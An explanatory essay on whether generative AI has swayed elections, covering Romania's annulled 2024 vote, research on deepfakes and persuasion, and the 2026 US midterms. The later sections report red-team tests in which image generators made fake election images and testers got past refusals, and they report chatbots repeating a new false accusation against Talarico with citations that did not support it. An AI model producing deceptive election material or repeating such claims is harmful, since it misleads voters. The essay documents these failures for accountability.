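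Russia's role was less certain than the article's wording suggests, although Myers and Thompson attributed the claim to officials. According to a passage that a reader posted beneath the Verfassungsblog article, the Times had reported in December 2024 that the released documents "provided no evidence of a Russian role". Botan's slides also report that a communications firm admitted funding part of the promotion on behalf of the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival. The French outlet Mediapart has since made a stronger case for Russian involvement. According to Romania Insider's *Romania reportedly holds hard evidence of Russian interference in 2024 presidential elections*, Mediapart described an operation led by Russia's foreign intelligence service that began in 2023. Coordinated TikTok accounts that simulated popular support were again a key element.

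Georgescu's challenge at the European Court of Human Rights didn't settle any of this because the court never weighed the evidence. It ruled his case inadmissible, mainly because the right to free elections he invoked applies to elections for legislatures, not for the Romanian presidency.

A court included AI among its reasons for annulling an election, but the case was built mainly on coordinated accounts, hidden payments and TikTok's recommendations. The public evidence doesn't support the claim that AI played a decisive role, at least if AI means generative AI.

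Generative AI is easier to find in the May 2025 rerun, which the article says brought "a new wave of fabrications". *The Ministry of Internal Affairs has identified and reported fake videos* (Lificiu, 2025) says the interior ministry reported TikTok videos that used deepfake techniques to present the nationalist George Simion, who lost to Nicușor Dan, as the winner.

### Foreign influence and public trust

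The claim that AI makes foreign influence faster and cheaper is better supported. Myers and Thompson reported that before Poland's 2025 presidential election, a Russian campaign made fake videos suggesting that Ukrainians were planning attacks to disrupt the voting. AI Incident Database's *Electoral integrity* lists reports of three Russian campaigns that used deepfake videos and fake news sites around Germany's February 2025 election. Videos like these once required actors or skilled editors.

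AI has probably made propaganda much cheaper to produce without making it much more persuasive, and cheaper production helps a propagandist only if production was the main obstacle. In August 2024, Microsoft's threat analysts wrote that nearly all the foreign actors they followed had tried to use AI, but many had gone back to older techniques, such as simple edits, false descriptions of real material and trusted logos on false stories. Atlantic Council (2024) quoted this finding and noted that few deepfakes had had the impact people feared. In Romania, too, most of the known money and effort went into getting videos seen rather than making them.

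The warning about public trust is harder to test because neither the panel's count nor the Romanian documents measure trust. Even before generative AI was widely available, many Americans believed that fraud had decided the 2020 vote. In Romania, the annulment may have harmed trust more than any fake did. Elena Lasconi, who had qualified for the runoff against Georgescu, called the ruling "illegal and illegitimate", and the Telegram network of Georgescu's supporters responded with "System Failure".

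### The loss of American monitoring teams

Myers and Thompson made a more modest claim about the United States, writing that there had been "numerous malign examples" of AI use in the 2024 presidential election. They reported that the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had warned the public about them, and that all three dismantled the teams behind those warnings after Trump returned to office.

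The closures are a serious loss even if the fakes of 2024 changed few votes. Journalists and platforms can often establish that a video is fake, but intelligence agencies are usually better placed to find out which government made it, and nearly half of the incidents in the panel's survey had no known source. The closures could also distort later research, because the panel drew partly on government statements. If officials publish fewer warnings, a similar count could fall even as the number of foreign fakes rises.

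## The case that AI made little difference, and the evidence since

Many researchers who studied the same elections came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Myers and Thompson. They accept that people used generative AI in 2024, but argue that it added little to what liars could already do, and that lies of any kind rarely change how people vote.

### The 78 deepfakes

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the first of these arguments in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They were partly checking their own earlier prediction that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. They reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of known political uses of AI in the 2024 elections worldwide. For each case, they judged whether the maker meant to deceive anyone and, if so, estimated what similar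 content would have cost without AI.

They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. These were most often campaign materials that candidates or their supporters had used AI to improve. For example, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' likenesses, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive people about politics.

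Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have made content similar to any of the deceptive items for a few hundred dollars at most. The fake Biden robocall played a single recording, so an impersonator could have recorded it.

The even split between deceptive and non-deceptive uses is a weaker measure of harm than it seems. Kapoor and Narayanan count chatbots' wrong answers about voting as non-deceptive, but acknowledge that such answers can do damage. Propaganda can also work without fooling anyone. NPR reported that Indonesia's Golkar party posted a video in which an AI version of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Few viewers can have thought he was alive, but some may have found the endorsement appealing.

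A narrower problem is that the cost estimates cover only one fake at a time. A few hundred dollars is not much for a single video but adds up quickly for thousands of posts in several languages. AI lowers that cost, especially for foreign intelligence agencies, as Nathaniel Persily argued in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan reply that distribution is the main bottleneck, because cheaper content still has to compete for the same attention, and Romania's annulled election supports their argument.

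They also think that people look for information that fits what they already believe. If so, misinformation mostly reaches people who need little convincing, so crude fakes are good enough. For example, somebody edited a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi to remove the word "not", so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 American election.

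Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this argument may apply best to close, polarized races between parties that can reach voters about equally well. In the first round in Romania, by contrast, a candidate with almost no support rose to first place within weeks. The argument is therefore weakest for the election that Myers and Thompson relied on most.

### Why votes are hard to move

Simon and Altay (2025) addressed the wider question in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a month after the Times article. They rely mainly on decades of research into persuasion. Voters often form party loyalties early in life and interpret new information through them. Income, social groups and personal experience also shape how people vote. A fake has to compete with these influences, and it first has to reach people who already have far more to read and watch than they have time for.

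Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. Another experiment, which removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, found no effect on turnout, polarization or how favorably people saw the candidates. If professional campaigns' advertising has so little effect, an anonymous deepfake seems unlikely to have much more. Studies of fact-checking also show that correcting a false belief hardly changes how people feel about a candidate. Acquiring a false belief may matter just as little, so even a voter who believes a fake may not change their vote.

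This is strong evidence against large effects in an ordinary general election. It is weaker for contests in which voters can rely less on party loyalty, such as primaries or a first round with many candidates. A campaign can also affect a result by changing who votes, without persuading anyone to switch sides. Simon and Altay cite an eight-month social media campaign, aimed at two million persuadable voters, that slightly changed who turned out, which could still matter in a very close race.

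They conclude that older influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, outweighed AI in 2024. PolitiFact's review of the American campaign supports this conclusion. According to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), viral falsehoods about vote counting, mail ballots and voting machines relied largely on written posts and on videos or pictures taken out of context. Trump repeatedly claimed that illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote, and didn't need AI to spread the idea. A Russian network used a staged video with an actor to accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run.

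Tuquero also reports Meta's statement that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated. Meta had an interest in a low number, and fact-checkers can count only the AI content they recognize. But the true share would have to be many times higher for AI to be a main source of falsehoods on Meta's platforms.

### Counting uses and measuring effects

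Neither the International Panel's count nor Kapoor and Narayanan's review measures an effect on voters. Experiments can measure one, and two papers published in December 2025 suggest that AI can be more persuasive than the research on advertising implies.

In the first, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. The larger shift was roughly four times what earlier studies had found for video ads. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing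 voters by around 10 points. The chatbots relied mostly on factual claims and evidence, some of which were inaccurate. David Rand, who had doubted that TikTok's labels would work, was one of the researchers.

The second paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain across more than 700 political issues. Additional training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. The same changes tended to make their claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less, which fits Simon and Altay's doubts about AI-driven targeting.

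These results challenge the view that hardly anything moves voters, but they don't show that AI moved many of them in 2024. The participants had agreed to a political conversation with a chatbot, and most voters never have one. A Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) found that only 8 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. People who do ask chatbots about politics mostly ask for facts, such as the election date, and much less often for a judgment about whom to support.

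Campaigns may also use chatbots to contact voters first. Bayar (2026) warned in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that these chatbots could give people false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. This use of AI resembles the experiments much more than a fake picture in a feed does, and it deserves more attention than it got in the 2025 Times article.

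Researchers at Utah Valley University tested fabricated media more directly and found that deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real media and seemed at least as credible, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. But if real political ads barely change votes, equally persuasive deepfakes won't change many either.

### What the lack of evidence means

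Skeptics can point out that nobody has shown a deepfake changing the result of a major election, but almost nobody has been able to check. Platforms hold the records of who saw which clip and what they did next, and outside researchers usually can't get those records. The experiment that removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram depended on access to people's feeds, and there seems to have been no similar experiment on AI fakes in 2024.

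Small effects are also hard to detect, even with good access. The study of social media ads needed its two million voters to distinguish a tiny change in turnout from no change. An AI fake with an effect of that size would almost certainly have gone unnoticed, so a lack of evidence doesn't mean there was no effect.

However, the missing data doesn't much support Myers and Thompson's claim either. They said that AI had played a decisive role in Romania, and that needs positive evidence. Campaigns rarely change votes in field experiments, so a small effect is a better guess than a large one until someone gets the data.

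### When people doubt real footage

Skeptics have a harder time dismissing the loss of trust, because it could do harm without changing any votes. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Persily said the main danger is that bad actors can dismiss real material as a deepfake, rather than that AI will dupe people. Researchers call the benefit of such false denials the liar's dividend. Politicians were already trying this tactic in 2024. Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated a crowd of Harris supporters. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN reported that he had made offensive comments on a pornography forum.

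Kapoor and Narayanan call the liar's dividend a real danger, but they set it aside because their essay is about false content. Their review therefore can't settle whether Myers and Thompson were right that AI is undermining faith in elections.

AI content may also do harm without deceiving anyone. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people may keep a bad feeling about a politician even when they know a video is synthetic. Constant vigilance is also tiring and can lead people to assume that everything is fake. Both effects are plausible, but neither account measures what happened to trust. Public worry is better documented. In a March 2026 Marist poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85 percent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

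Simon and Altay argue that alarmed discussion of AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. If they are right, warnings like those in the Times could add to the problem. Lost trust should count as harm even when no votes change, since elections depend on the losers accepting the result. But nobody has separated the damage done by AI fakes from the damage done by politicians who falsely say an election was stolen, and the politicians have probably done much more.

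### Safeguards and better tools

If 2024 was calm because the tools were weak and companies were careful, it is a poor guide to later elections. Several of the experts Tuquero interviewed credited safeguards and new state laws with limiting the harm. OpenAI blocked images of real people, and OpenAI and Meta said their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) adds that fakes in 2024 often had visible flaws, such as hands with too many fingers, and that campaigns feared a public backlash if they used AI.

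These explanations are probably partly right. But the safeguards were not very tight, since PolitiFact easily got Meta's AI to produce images that supported the story about Haitians eating pets. And anyone a chatbot refused could have made a cheapfake instead.

Chatbots now handle familiar election lies well, at least in text. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested six of them with false claims based on the profiles and posts of real election deniers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure. They made small mistakes. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker would not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which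 no state requires. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model it tested affirmed misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time, though Gemini hedged in 18 percent of its responses and Meta's Muse Spark in 22 percent.

Every image generator the Brennan Center tested produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. The testers easily got around some refusals. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, but Gemini put the ballots back when the testers gave it the picture and asked it to. Most chatbots also failed to recognize fakes, even ones they had made.

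The center repeated the image tests in October, and Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reported that OpenAI was the only company that had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons. Gemini had stopped visibly watermarking its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. These results support the people who warned against treating 2024 as a guide, but they don't show that anyone used the pictures to deceive voters.

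### The Talarico video

A case from Texas complicates the argument that AI helps only with production. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began there, someone posted a video on X in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated. The real man whose name it used said he was not the person in it, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026).

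More than 850,000 people viewed the video within a day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian group that analysts had tied to the staged video about Harris. The group had also spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, in 2024. So far this fits the skeptics' argument well, because AI had changed how the group made its accusations but had not much changed what they were.

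The next morning's events fit it less well. NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that generative AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but not to distribute. Here AI products distributed the claim for free, and with more apparent authority than an anonymous account has.

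This seems to contradict the good results in the Brennan Center and ISD tests, but the Brennan Center used well-known falsehoods, such as claims of rigged voting machines, which journalists and officials have rebutted many times. A new accusation has no rebuttals for a chatbot to find. Chatbots are therefore likely to be least reliable in the first hours after a fake appears, and a campaign can release one just before people vote.

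Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis and once directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argued that chatbots could help Russian content reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. Her claim goes further than the evidence, because only the video's views are known, not how many people got the false answer. People would also usually need to have heard the rumor before asking about it.

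### The 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were a harder test of the skeptics' view because AI tools had improved and campaigns were much more willing to use them. In one ad, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm showed a realistic AI version of Talarico reciting social media posts he had written years earlier. The words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. By mid-October, political groups had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated ads, most of them from Republican campaigns, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). At least 29 states had laws restricting AI in campaign ads by then, but there was no federal rule.

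Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race, and Republicans lost badly across the country. Most people would conclude from this what the title of Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) says. That is probably close to the truth, though election results alone can't prove it. The fakes weren't enough to beat Talarico, but he might have won by more without them, and many Republicans would have lost in such a bad year whatever ads they ran.

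Whether Thompson has assessed the midterms cannot be confirmed. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had a lot left to try.
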